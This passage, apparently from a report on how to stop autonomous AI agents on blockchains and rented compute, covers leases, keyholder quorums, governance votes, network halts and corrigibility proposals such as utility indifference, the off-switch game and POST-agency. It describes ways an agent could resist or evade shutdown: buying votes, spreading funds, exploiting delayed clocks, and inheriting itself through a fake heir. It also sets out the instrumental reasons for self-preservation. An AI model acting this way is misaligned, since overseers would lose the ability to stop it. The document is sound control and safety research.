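The harm from an overrun depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that makes one trade a second could make 4,380 trades in 73 minutes. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used as well as how long it lasts. In his simulation, an agent with a credential valid for 60 time steps made 6,000 calls after revocation, whereas one with a credential valid for 50 calls made 50, however fast it worked. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, also recommends such limits, because it considers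 revocation down a chain of delegated credentials "largely unsolved".

These limits apply to each credential separately, so a thousand copies with 50 calls each could still make 50,000 calls. A single call could also empty the wallet, so the agent needs a spending limit as well as a limit on the number of calls.

An expired lease also doesn't cancel requests the agent has already submitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that only the service carrying out a submitted request can prevent its effect. Withdrawing the credential blocks another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded.

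### The price of a short lease

A shorter lease reduces the overrun but makes the agent more dependent on the renewal service. The table assumes a finality time of 13 minutes, no clock error, and copies that renew halfway through each lease.

| Lease | Longest overrun | Longest renewal outage that every copy is sure to survive | Renewals per day for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 576,000 |
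| 1 hour | 73 minutes | 30 minutes | 48,000 |
| 1 day | 24 hours 13 minutes | 12 hours | 2,000 |

If the renewal service fails for longer than the leases last, every agent that depends on it stops, including those nobody wanted to stop. An attacker could cause such a failure. A trading agent might miss a few trades, but an agent that schedules deliveries to a hospital could do more harm by stopping than by carrying on. Papernot similarly argues that as institutions rely more on AI, cutting off computing power will also halt legitimate work.

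A service that has lost its connection to the overseer can't tell an outage from a deliberate stop. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes, preparing some in advance and allowing a grace period, and reports that together these measures reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% even when the network was losing many messages. Using several routes needn't delay a stop, but a grace period also gives an agent extra time after a real stop. Heartbeats prepared in advance could do the same unless the overseer can cancel them.

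An agent can instead check with a central service before every action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this as usually worth the delay because revocation takes effect quickly, although it also discusses credentials that expire after about five minutes. But an agent that has to ask before every action can't keep working through even a brief outage. A lease of several minutes seems better for an agent spread across many countries and providers, unless a single action could be disastrous.

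### Who has to check the lease

Whoever receives an agent's payment request has to check the agent's lease when the request arrives, as the services in Deochake's design do. Even an obedient agent that checks its own lease and shuts down when it expires can send a payment too late. Suppose the agent checks at 12:59, finds that it has a minute left and prepares a payment. The machine then suspends it for an hour. When the agent resumes, it sends the payment without checking the lease again, an hour too late.

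An enclave generally has to get the date from outside. The machine's owner can't forge a time server's signature but can delay its reply. If the server signs "12:30" and the owner holds the message until 13:30, the enclave's clock will be an hour behind, which prolongs the lease. Some processors protect a counter that measures elapsed time, which lets the enclave detect a slow reply but doesn't give it the date after a restart. Attestation doesn't help either because, as Deochake notes, it proves which program the hardware loaded but doesn't show that the program still has permission to run.

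If the agent's money is in a smart contract, the contract can check the lease against the time recorded in each block, which the machine's owner can't influence. It can also refuse payments once a revocation takes effect on the chain, even if the lease hasn't expired. RevGuard, a hackathon prototype described on HackQuest, combines the two methods. Its builders claim that whichever takes effect first stops the agent, so blocking the revocation only delays the stop until the lease expires. They report that it passed 21 tests against simulated attackers, but nobody appears to have tried it on an agent in use. It also wouldn't restrain an agent whose money is in an ordinary account under its own key.

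Machine owners could also enforce leases by shutting down any copy that fails to renew. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building such a check into AI chips, so that they wouldn't run without a valid licence. According to Axios, it thinks existing versions would need better protection against tampering, and countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips. Until then, the check depends on machine owners, and an agent with money could keep running by paying just one owner who ignores expired leases.

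## Who may order a stop: keyholder quorums, votes and network operators

A stop order or a lease works only if somebody has the authority to use it. On decentralised infrastructure, an agent's builders can give that authority to a group of keyholders, to everyone who owns a certain token, or to nobody. If nobody has it, the decision may fall to the operators of the underlying networks, who never agreed to supervise the agent.

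### Should anyone have the power?

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a way for many paid participants to train and run a large model together over the internet. Each holds only a piece of the model, and nobody can assemble the whole. The "No-Off Problem" is that the model keeps working as long as the participants still online hold all its pieces between them. To stop it, the participants would all have to leave at about the same time.

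Volunteer networks have never assembled as much computing power as the largest companies, so Long expects that participants will need a share of the model's earnings. Those payments would make the model harder to stop, because they would give participants a reason to stay and newcomers a reason to replace anyone who leaves. A sufficiently persuasive model could also recruit people itself.

As an emergency measure, Long suggests that outsiders could join a training run that looks dangerous and submit bad updates until they ruin the model. This works only if the network checks just a sample of the contributions. If it could easily check all of them, physical disruption, such as cutting communications, might be the only option left. Bad updates also can't damage a finished model, because participants who only run it no longer accept updates.

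Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of such training but still thinks decentralised training lowers risk overall. A few companies would no longer control the most capable models, and anyone could inspect the training data for hidden manipulation. People also couldn't strip the safeguards from a model that nobody holds in full, as they can from one they download. These advantages are real but mostly concern misuse and the concentration of power. Correcting a dangerous model would also need many people's agreement, just as removing its safeguards would. Long doesn't estimate how likely or how harmful an unstoppable model would be, so his overall conclusion is a judgement. He also works for Pluralis Research, which develops this kind of training.

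*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) presents the case for being able to shut models down, since they may be misaligned (pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) or fall into the wrong hands. Even a downloadable model needs specialised processors to run at scale, and these are mostly in large data centres where governments can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious place to intervene, and the paper identifies no clear solution to Long's problem.

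People who build decentralised agents often object to a stop power because they don't trust whoever would hold it. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. One developer said that people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. Another interviewee liked that an agent keeps carrying out an agreed policy after the people involved have left.

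The developer who praised agents for holding their own keys also compared the arrangement to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another described how people spammed a Spore.fun agent with posts about "Betty's token" until it treated the token as its own. Hu and colleagues found most of their interviewees through personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of how builders reason than of how many hold each view.

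Hu and colleagues see a dilemma in kill switches. Without one, nobody can intervene when the model misbehaves, but with one, users have to trust a human again. The fear of a sell-off concerns control of the money, so the dilemma is less severe if whoever can pause the agent can't move its funds. That person could still profit by betting against the agent's token before pausing it, or by demanding payment to lift the pause. One interviewee suggested giving the power to freeze an agent to a group of "counselors" or joint keyholders. Including a stop power before release seems sensible, because builders can reduce its dangers by dividing it and limiting how long a pause lasts, but may be unable to add it later.

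The interviews also add to the doubt that Spore.fun's developers could end an agent whenever they liked. One developer described the kill switch as an automatic rule, under which the server stops running any agent whose market value falls for two weeks.

### How many keyholders should have to agree

The usual way to divide the power to stop an agent is an m-of-n scheme. The agent's contract or enclave program lists the public keys of n keyholders and stops the agent when any m of them have signed the order. The threshold m must be high enough that a few stolen keys aren't enough to stop the agent wrongfully, but low enough that a few absent keyholders can't prevent a stop that everyone else wants.

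Suppose the token-trading agent has seven keyholders. When it needs stopping, each is available and willing to sign with probability p = 0.8. Over a year, there is a probability c = 0.05 that an attacker gains control of any given key. If these events are independent, the chance that at least m keyholders sign is

S(m) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k keyholders out of n. Replacing p with c gives F(m), the chance that attackers control at least m keys and can order a wrongful stop.

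| Signatures needed out of 7 | Chance that a needed stop succeeds | Chance that attackers can force a stop | Missing keyholders who prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.96% | 4.4% | 6 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.02% | 4 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 0.0006% | 3 |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.00001% | 2 |

The best number depends on what each mistake costs. Let r be the chance that the agent needs stopping during the year, H the harm if the stop fails, and W the cost of a wrongful stop. The expected loss is

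r(1 − S(m))H + F(m)W.

With these figures, three signatures are best when rH is between about an eighth of W and nine times W. If the trading agent would lose only a day's business from a wrongful stop, W is small and two signatures may be enough. An agent that schedules hospital deliveries might need four.

Keyholders aren't really independent, though. They may use the same wallet software, work for the same company or live under the same government. Suppose there is a 3% chance that one flaw exposes all seven keys, while each key's total risk remains 5%. With four signatures required, the chance of a wrongful stop is then 3%, about 150 times the figure in the table. Raising the requirement from two signatures to six reduces that chance only from 3.8% to 3%. Absences can also coincide. If there is a 10% chance that all seven keyholders are out of reach at once, a needed stop can succeed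 at most 90% of the time, however many signatures are required.

In 2022, thieves needed five of nine keys to steal from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine. Those keys authorised withdrawals, but a quorum that authorises stops has the same weakness if one organisation holds most of the keys needed. Recruiting keyholders with different employers, software and countries may therefore do more good than requiring another signature.

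### Emergency councils and token votes

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) distinguishes a fixed group of keyholders, which may answer to nobody, from a council, which has a limited mandate and may have to justify its decisions afterwards, and from a formal vote or other community-wide decision. Elem and Talmon examined 705 attacks on blockchain systems and found that how long an attack took to contain varied with who had the authority to act. They expect small groups to be faster and votes to have more legitimacy.

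Votes can be slow. Compound, a lending service whose voting rules many other projects have copied, has allowed two days for review, three for voting and another two before a decision takes effect. In that week, an agent making one trade a second could make 604,800 trades. The vote is also public, so the agent could read the proposal and move its money before the vote ended.

Low turnout makes a token vote cheap to win. If the owners of only 5% of the tokens vote, somebody who buys slightly more than 5% can outvote them all. A minimum turnout raises the price, but it also lets opponents block a stop by not voting. Suppose the rules require votes from 20% of the tokens, and owners of 15% want to stop the agent. Opponents with 6% can block the stop by not voting, whereas voting against it would bring turnout to 21% and they would lose.

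In September 2026 an attacker bought enough tokens to pass a proposal on Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into long-term maintenance earlier that year. According to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, the tokens reportedly cost $20,199, and the proposal gave the attacker control of two applications with $9.3 million in assets. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", although Protos doesn't report that an AI agent was involved. An agent with its own money could also buy votes, including votes on whether to stop it. Spore.fun's first agent had $114,072 in May 2025, more than five times the reported cost of the Neutron tokens.

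Some attackers vote with borrowed tokens instead of buying them. They use flash loans, which they take out and repay within a single transaction. Elem and Talmon cite research that attributes more than $300 million in losses to flash loans, manipulated votes and coercion.

A council can act first and leave the final decision to a vote. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council for emergencies. In April 2026 thieves took at least $293 million from Kelp, a service that issues tokens backed by deposited ether. About three days later, the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from a wallet linked to the theft into one the thieves couldn't use. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine members voted in favour after hours of debate, and that the council had consulted law enforcement. Nine is the number the council's emergency rules require,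 so the count doesn't show whether anyone was opposed, although Bitcoinist takes it as a sign of how divided the council was.

Once the council had frozen the money, only a vote of token holders could move it again (Frances, 2026, *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*). Arbitrum said the freeze hadn't affected other users. Critics replied on X that a network whose council can freeze someone's money isn't decentralised.

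A requirement of nine signatures out of 12 suits decisions that can wait. If each member is available with probability 0.8, at least nine can sign only 79% of the time. If they have several days and each member's availability rises to 0.95, at least nine can sign 99.8% of the time. For an agent that trades every second, it might be better to let two keyholders pause it for a day and require five, or a vote, to extend the pause or change the agent's code.

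Extensions also need limits. Elem and Talmon compare these arrangements with emergency powers in democracies, which can outlast the emergency. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes that separate bodies write an agent's rules, carry out its work and judge the results, with a "Judicial DAO" to hear disputes (a DAO is an organisation that runs largely through token votes and smart contracts). This might prevent those who want an agent stopped from also judging whether they were right. But the proposal comes from the foundation developing the system, and its case study illustrates the design without testing it in use.

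### When network operators step in

If an agent's contract has no pause function, its keyholders and token holders cannot pause it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that an agent running entirely in smart contracts would be hard to stop "without pausing the entire network". Network operators have paused whole networks and changed network rules, usually because of a theft.

| Case | Who decided | How quickly | Money involved | Effect on everyone else |
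|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Ethereum's miners and node operators, after an advisory token vote | About five weeks | Ether worth roughly $50 million | Ethereum split into two blockchains |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Validators, at the developers' request | A few hours | $570 million, of which about $100 million had left | No transactions for about eight hours |
| Cetus, on Sui, 2025 | Validators, then a vote weighted by stake | Hours for the freeze, about a week for the vote | $162 million frozen, out of roughly $220 million | Other users could carry on |
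| Liquid, 2026 | The federation of firms that manages it | After about 95% of the reserves had gone | $320 million | No new transactions |
| Cosmos Hub, 2026 | Validators | Before the attacker had moved most of the money out | About $2.2 million, out of $9.5 million stolen on Neutron | No transactions for more than 24 hours |

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. A flaw let an attacker withdraw ether repeatedly, but the fund's rules kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. Owners of only about 5% of ether took part in an advisory vote, and most of them supported a hard fork, a change of rules that old software won't accept. The new software moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Opponents objected that the contract had run as written and that changing the result broke the promise of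 a blockchain nobody could alter. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, so Ethereum's operators reversed the theft on only one of the two resulting blockchains.

On BNB Chain, an attacker tricked a bridge into paying out two million newly created tokens. The developers contacted the validators one by one and persuaded them to halt the chain. This was possible because only 26 validators were active, which also led critics to ask how decentralised the network was. Elem and Talmon classify the halt as the act of a small group of keyholders. The operators also put a list of blocked addresses directly into the chain's software.

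Sui's validators used a narrower method after the theft from Cetus, an exchange on their network. They refused transactions from the thieves' addresses and kept processing everyone else's. This froze the $162 million but couldn't return it, so they held a vote weighted by stake, the tokens that people deposit to back a validator. A 90.9% majority of the stake approved a change that let the money move without the thieves' signatures. Cetus's customers could get some of their money back, but critics pointed out that validators could use the same power to take anyone's money. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added the ability fairly easily.

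Having identifiable managers doesn't guarantee a quick response. A federation of more than 80 firms manages Liquid, a network that exchanges use to settle bitcoin trades quickly. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars) reports that Liquid announced a halt after about 4,000 of the 4,200 bitcoin in its reserves had gone. Liquid described those responsible as purported "white-hat" hackers, who remove funds to expose a flaw and intend to return them.

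In response to the attack on Neutron, the validators of a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub, halted their own network to hold 1.2 million Cosmos Hub tokens, worth $2.2 million, in the attacker's address. The halt left every other Cosmos Hub user without service for a day. Neutron's own pause trapped an estimated $5 million, and Protos reports that the attacker got away with only about 20% of the $9.5 million.

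### From stopping thieves to stopping agents

These cases are good evidence that people can intervene on a blockchain, but weaker evidence that anyone could stop an AI agent, because the operators were protecting money. Freezing the trading agent's wallet, for example, would leave its copies running. Halting the network would stop an agent like Costanza, whose decisions all pass through one contract, but it would also stop everyone else on the network.

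Operators can act only on their own network. After a theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, Arbitrum's council froze 8,426 ether. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites an estimate that the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which means the council had frozen about 2% of the attacker's ether. An agent that expected a freeze could likewise spread its money over several blockchains.

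Operators may also be less willing to act against an agent than against a large theft. A large theft has obvious victims, a known address and a visible sum, and it threatens confidence in the network. An agent that harasses people or helps with fraud may make only small, ordinary-looking payments for computing, and validators earn fees from them. Even the attack on Neutron involved more than 80 times as much money as Spore.fun's first agent had. Operators are unlikely to halt a network over such an agent unless it threatens something much larger.

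A narrow measure would be easier to justify. Elem and Talmon found that interventions aimed at particular accounts or functions contained attacks at least as successfully as broader ones, and were slightly faster at the median. Operators may halt a whole network only when an attack is already harder to contain, so a narrow measure might not have worked as well in those cases. Still, the finding suggests trying a targeted freeze first if the agent's accounts are known. If the agent's builders included a pause function, using it is better still, because validators don't have to judge what the agent is doing.

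### Agents whose principal has died or vanished

An agent may also have a working stop key but nobody left who can use it. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call an agent "feral" if it keeps running after its principal has died, lost the keys or, in the case of a DAO, dissolved through lack of interest. The blockchain doesn't record the loss, and nobody is watching for changes in the agent's behaviour.

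Hu and Fangting imagine an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, people with verified identities vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. Hu and Fangting reject termination on death because there would be no off switch to inherit. But an agent that can transfer itself to an heir on proof of death could also shut down on the same proof.

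Hu and Fangting then used language models to help play out attacks on their own standard. A thief bribes witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or conceals a death and keeps the agent's earnings. An heir to a valuable agent has a reason to kill its owner. More witnesses, waiting periods and identity checks make all this harder. In the last attack, the agent itself hires people to pass the identity checks, invents a human heir and inherits itself. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between checks and attacks never ends. The last scenario shows how the rule could fail, but it isn't evidence that any existing agent could do this. A builder who wanted an agent without an owner could also ignore the standard, because Ethereum standards of this kind are conventions that validators don't enforce.

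In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine an agent that starts work only after its principal's death, to carry out that person's will. (This is Iris Long, not the Alexander Long who wrote about the No-Off Problem.) Anyone may put down a deposit and claim that the principal has died, and stronger evidence shortens the time for objections. Any authenticated sign of life from the principal cancels the process. Once the claim is final, nobody can change the will, and the agent ends only through a mechanism the principal agreed to beforehand.

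The principal therefore chooses once who may order a stop and can never correct a bad choice. A human executor can disobey a will. Franz Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we can read *The Trial* because Brod refused. An agent that follows its will exactly can't be overruled unless the will provides for it. So far Hu and Long have only a website where people write such wills and test them in simulations.

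Appointing several keyholders protects an agent from the loss of one person, but keyholders who die or lose their keys still need to be replaced. Suppose that each year every keyholder of the trading agent has a 5% chance of dying or losing the key, and nobody replaces them. After ten years, about four of the seven would still have working keys on average. If a stop requires four signatures and each remaining keyholder is available 80% of the time, the chance of getting enough signatures falls from 96.7% to about 45% over those ten years. The scheme should ask keyholders to confirm regularly that they still have their keys, and allow the others to replace those who don't reply.

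A lease can stop an agent whose principal is missing, without requiring proof of death. A one-month lease expires within a month of the principal's last renewal, whatever the reason they stopped renewing. If a principal spent six weeks in hospital without renewing, the agent would stop, but the principal could restart it.

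## Designs that make an agent accept its own shutdown

A signed order from the right keyholders stops the token-trading agent only if the agent obeys it. Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that would obey, all of which address the problem that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

### Why an agent might resist

Suppose the trading agent's only goal is to make money for its principal. It makes none after it stops, so preventing a stop serves the goal whenever prevention costs less than the agent would go on to earn. An agent that fetches coffee has the same reason to keep running. This is called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, because those means help with many goals.

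*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Only the rooms lead to further choices. If we don't know what the agent wants, its best outcome probably lies in one of the rooms, because most of the outcomes do. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

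In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a solution would have to achieve. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause someone else to.
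- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Meeting some of these requirements is easy, but meeting all of them is hard. An agent that switches itself off as soon as it starts never resists shutdown, but it does no work either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a broader list from Soares and colleagues, under which an agent also doesn't deceive its programmers and tends to repair a broken shutdown button. Repair matters on rented machines, where the "button" is a network link that somebody else runs.

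### Compensating the agent for stopping

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown by compensating it for what it would lose. As *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the designer adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function (the score it tries to maximise) so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as carrying on. If the trading agent expects 7 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, the term adds 7 to stopping. The agent then gains nothing by blocking a stop order, so it won't spend even a cent to do so.

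An agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown gains nothing by keeping its shutdown button working. Suppose two machine owners offer the same processor, and one charges a dollar less but has a connection that loses stop orders. An indifferent agent takes the cheaper machine and ends up out of reach, even though it has no wish to escape. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports a related limit from Soares and colleagues' work: at best, this approach leaves an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Nayebi adds that indifference doesn't make an agent honest.

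A bad connection at least gives an indifferent agent no new reason to resist shutdown, because the correction to its utility function applies however likely people are to reach the agent. It is less clear how to build such an agent today, since a language model has no explicit utility function to which a designer could add a term. Cullen and colleagues say that many proposals for shutdownable agents are either difficult to implement with machine learning or hard to test on current systems.

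### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to design an agent with a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the agent's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, state its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human is rational, waiting for the human to permit or block an action is never worse for the agent than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the human. A rational human permits good actions and blocks bad ones, so the agent can learn from the human's decision whether the action is good.

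In an example with invented numbers, the trading agent is considering a trade worth +10 to its principal with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The principal can tell which value is correct.

Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Asking first: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The agent should ask, and the difference of 2 is the expected loss that the principal prevents.

This reasoning weakens if the principal makes mistakes. If the principal gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth 9(1 − q) − 2q, or 9 − 11q, so the agent stops asking once q exceeds about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have the switch, and give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. They also prove that an agent certain of what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*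 (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, extends the analysis to any beliefs the agent might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

The agent in the game also starts with the right goal, which is to do what is best for the human. The design therefore helps when an agent is unsure how to serve people. It doesn't help when training has left the agent with a different goal and no doubt about it, because the agent then has nothing to learn from the human's decision.

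### When nobody answers

The principal of an agent on a compute market may be unable to answer because they are asleep, dead or cut off by a machine owner. Suppose the principal answers with probability r, and the agent does nothing if it gets no reply. Suppose also that asking is worth 9 if the principal answers and 0 if not, while acting at once is worth 7. Asking then has an expected value of 9r, so the agent asks only if r is at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If one message in four goes unanswered, even an agent designed only to serve its principal's interests will act without permission.

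How reliable the connection has to be depends on how confident the agent is:

| Chance that the trade is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who always answers | How often the principal must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 14% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

An agent that is 99% sure it is right will tolerate almost no silence from its overseers, even though it may be wrong. If it keeps learning after release and grows more confident, it will defer less. If its code is sealed in an enclave, nobody can restore its original uncertainty.

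Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human's response is random and unrelated to whether the action is good, waiting for it is never better than the agent's best alternative. Losing a message in transit is random in this sense. It is as likely to prevent a good trade as a bad one, so it gives the agent no information about whether the trade was good.

The agent could ask again. If each attempt gets an answer half the time, the chance of getting an answer is 75% after two attempts and 87.5% after three, which is enough in the 90% case. But there may not be time to retry before the trade, and the failures may share a cause, such as a machine owner who is holding back every message. That owner could make a well-meaning agent act alone just by keeping it offline.

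If the agent treated silence as consent, it would have no incentive to skip the question, because asking would be worth 9r + 7(1 − r) = 7 + 2r, which is never less than 7. But anyone who cut the link would also cut off all oversight. It seems safer for builders to make "do nothing without a reply" a fixed rule that the agent can't override, at least for large or irreversible actions, and to accept the trades it will miss. An agent that defers only because of expected value has the least reason to defer when the connection is bad, which is also when a mistake can go uncorrected for longest.

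### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes a condition on an agent's preferences that doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its principal. He calls it "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, so it can want more money rather than less, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

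A POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. It prefers a long life with $2 to a long life with $1, but has no preference between either of them and a short life with nothing. This differs from ordinary indifference. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding a dollar to the long one makes it prefer the long one. Related theorems by Thornley and by Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent with a complete ranking of its options will almost always want either to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

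Thornley argues that a POST-agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whether it resists or not, it sees some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late, so it is choosing between two gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel selects won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. It follows that a POST-agent never gives anything up to shift probability between a shorter life and a longer one, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

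He illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown to gain more time to make them. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown even with a useless goal.

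The result holds only if resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have put into its goal. Thornley argues that it nearly always does, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power. He discusses two exceptions. First, an agent might block a shutdown button by accident, for instance by building its factory on top of it, so he proposes having several independent ways to stop the agent. Second, an agent might treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and therefore expect to achieve more if it tries. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so an agent reasoning this way would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

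The accidental case is more worrying on a compute market. A neutral agent, like an indifferent one, would prefer a machine that costs a dollar less and loses stop orders, because the agent has an extra dollar however long it runs. Several stop channels would help less than Thornley hopes if they all pass through the same owner's network connection.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares a POST-agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he would rather not have paid whether or not he goes to jail, and so doesn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that it could lengthen its life and do more good. In researchers' small test worlds, pressing a button can give an agent time to collect more coins. The agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain, so there is no upper limit on how many it might forgo.

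Thornley answers a version of this argument. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no such preference between running for a long time and running for a short time, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency but doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, which is that the agent's principal cares how long it works. Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with others that run for the same time, differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

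Neutrality+, an extension of the condition, at least lets such agents plan ahead. Thornley's example is a choice between $1 for the user now and $3 later, with a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the $3 arrives. The agent adds up what the user would get if shutdown came before the $3 arrived and if it came after, without weighting the two cases by probability. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would also invest if the chance of early shutdown were 99%, because the scores would be the same.

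The drawback is greatest for an agent that pays for its own machines. Suppose next week's rent is $70, and there is a small chance that the owner will let the agent stay without paying. However long the agent then runs, it is $70 better off if it didn't pay. Paying only makes a longer run more likely, and a neutral agent won't give up money for that. If the agents on Spore.fun had these preferences, they would let their rentals lapse unless someone else paid or a separate program paid automatically. A builder who wants an agent to last would dislike this, but it is valuable when nobody can switch the agent off.

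Whether anyone can train capable agents to be neutral is still open. Thornley and colleagues first tried in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues went on to train larger ones. An agent runs through the same grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward for each coin is multiplied by

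λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is 0.9, i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. With two lengths, an agent that picks the same one for the third time running gets 0.9 of the ordinary reward, whereas one that switches on the third run gets about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random.

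In grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained with two standard methods scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 is the maximum. They were 11% and 18% more useful than conventionally trained agents, perhaps because the randomness kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. So the training method works on small problems, but none of these agents could actually have resisted shutdown. A model that is neutral about coins in a grid also may not be neutral about a trading account.

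An agent's neutrality about shutdown doesn't depend on a human responding, so a poor connection doesn't weaken it the way it weakens deference in the off-switch game. Sealed code is a bigger problem. Attestation can confirm that an enclave contains the model that passed the tests, but nobody can retrain that model if its training fails in a new situation.

### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. It does useful work because that work leads to its being shut down. Such an agent has no reason to prevent its shutdown, or to gather money and power for the long term.

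An obvious objection to giving an agent the goal of being shut down is that it will stop too soon. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a mathematical version of such an agent, in which every state of the world has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson propose keeping shutdown out of the agent's reach until it has done its work. They see another advantage in this, because an agent that became able to get around its restrictions would use that ability to switch itself off.

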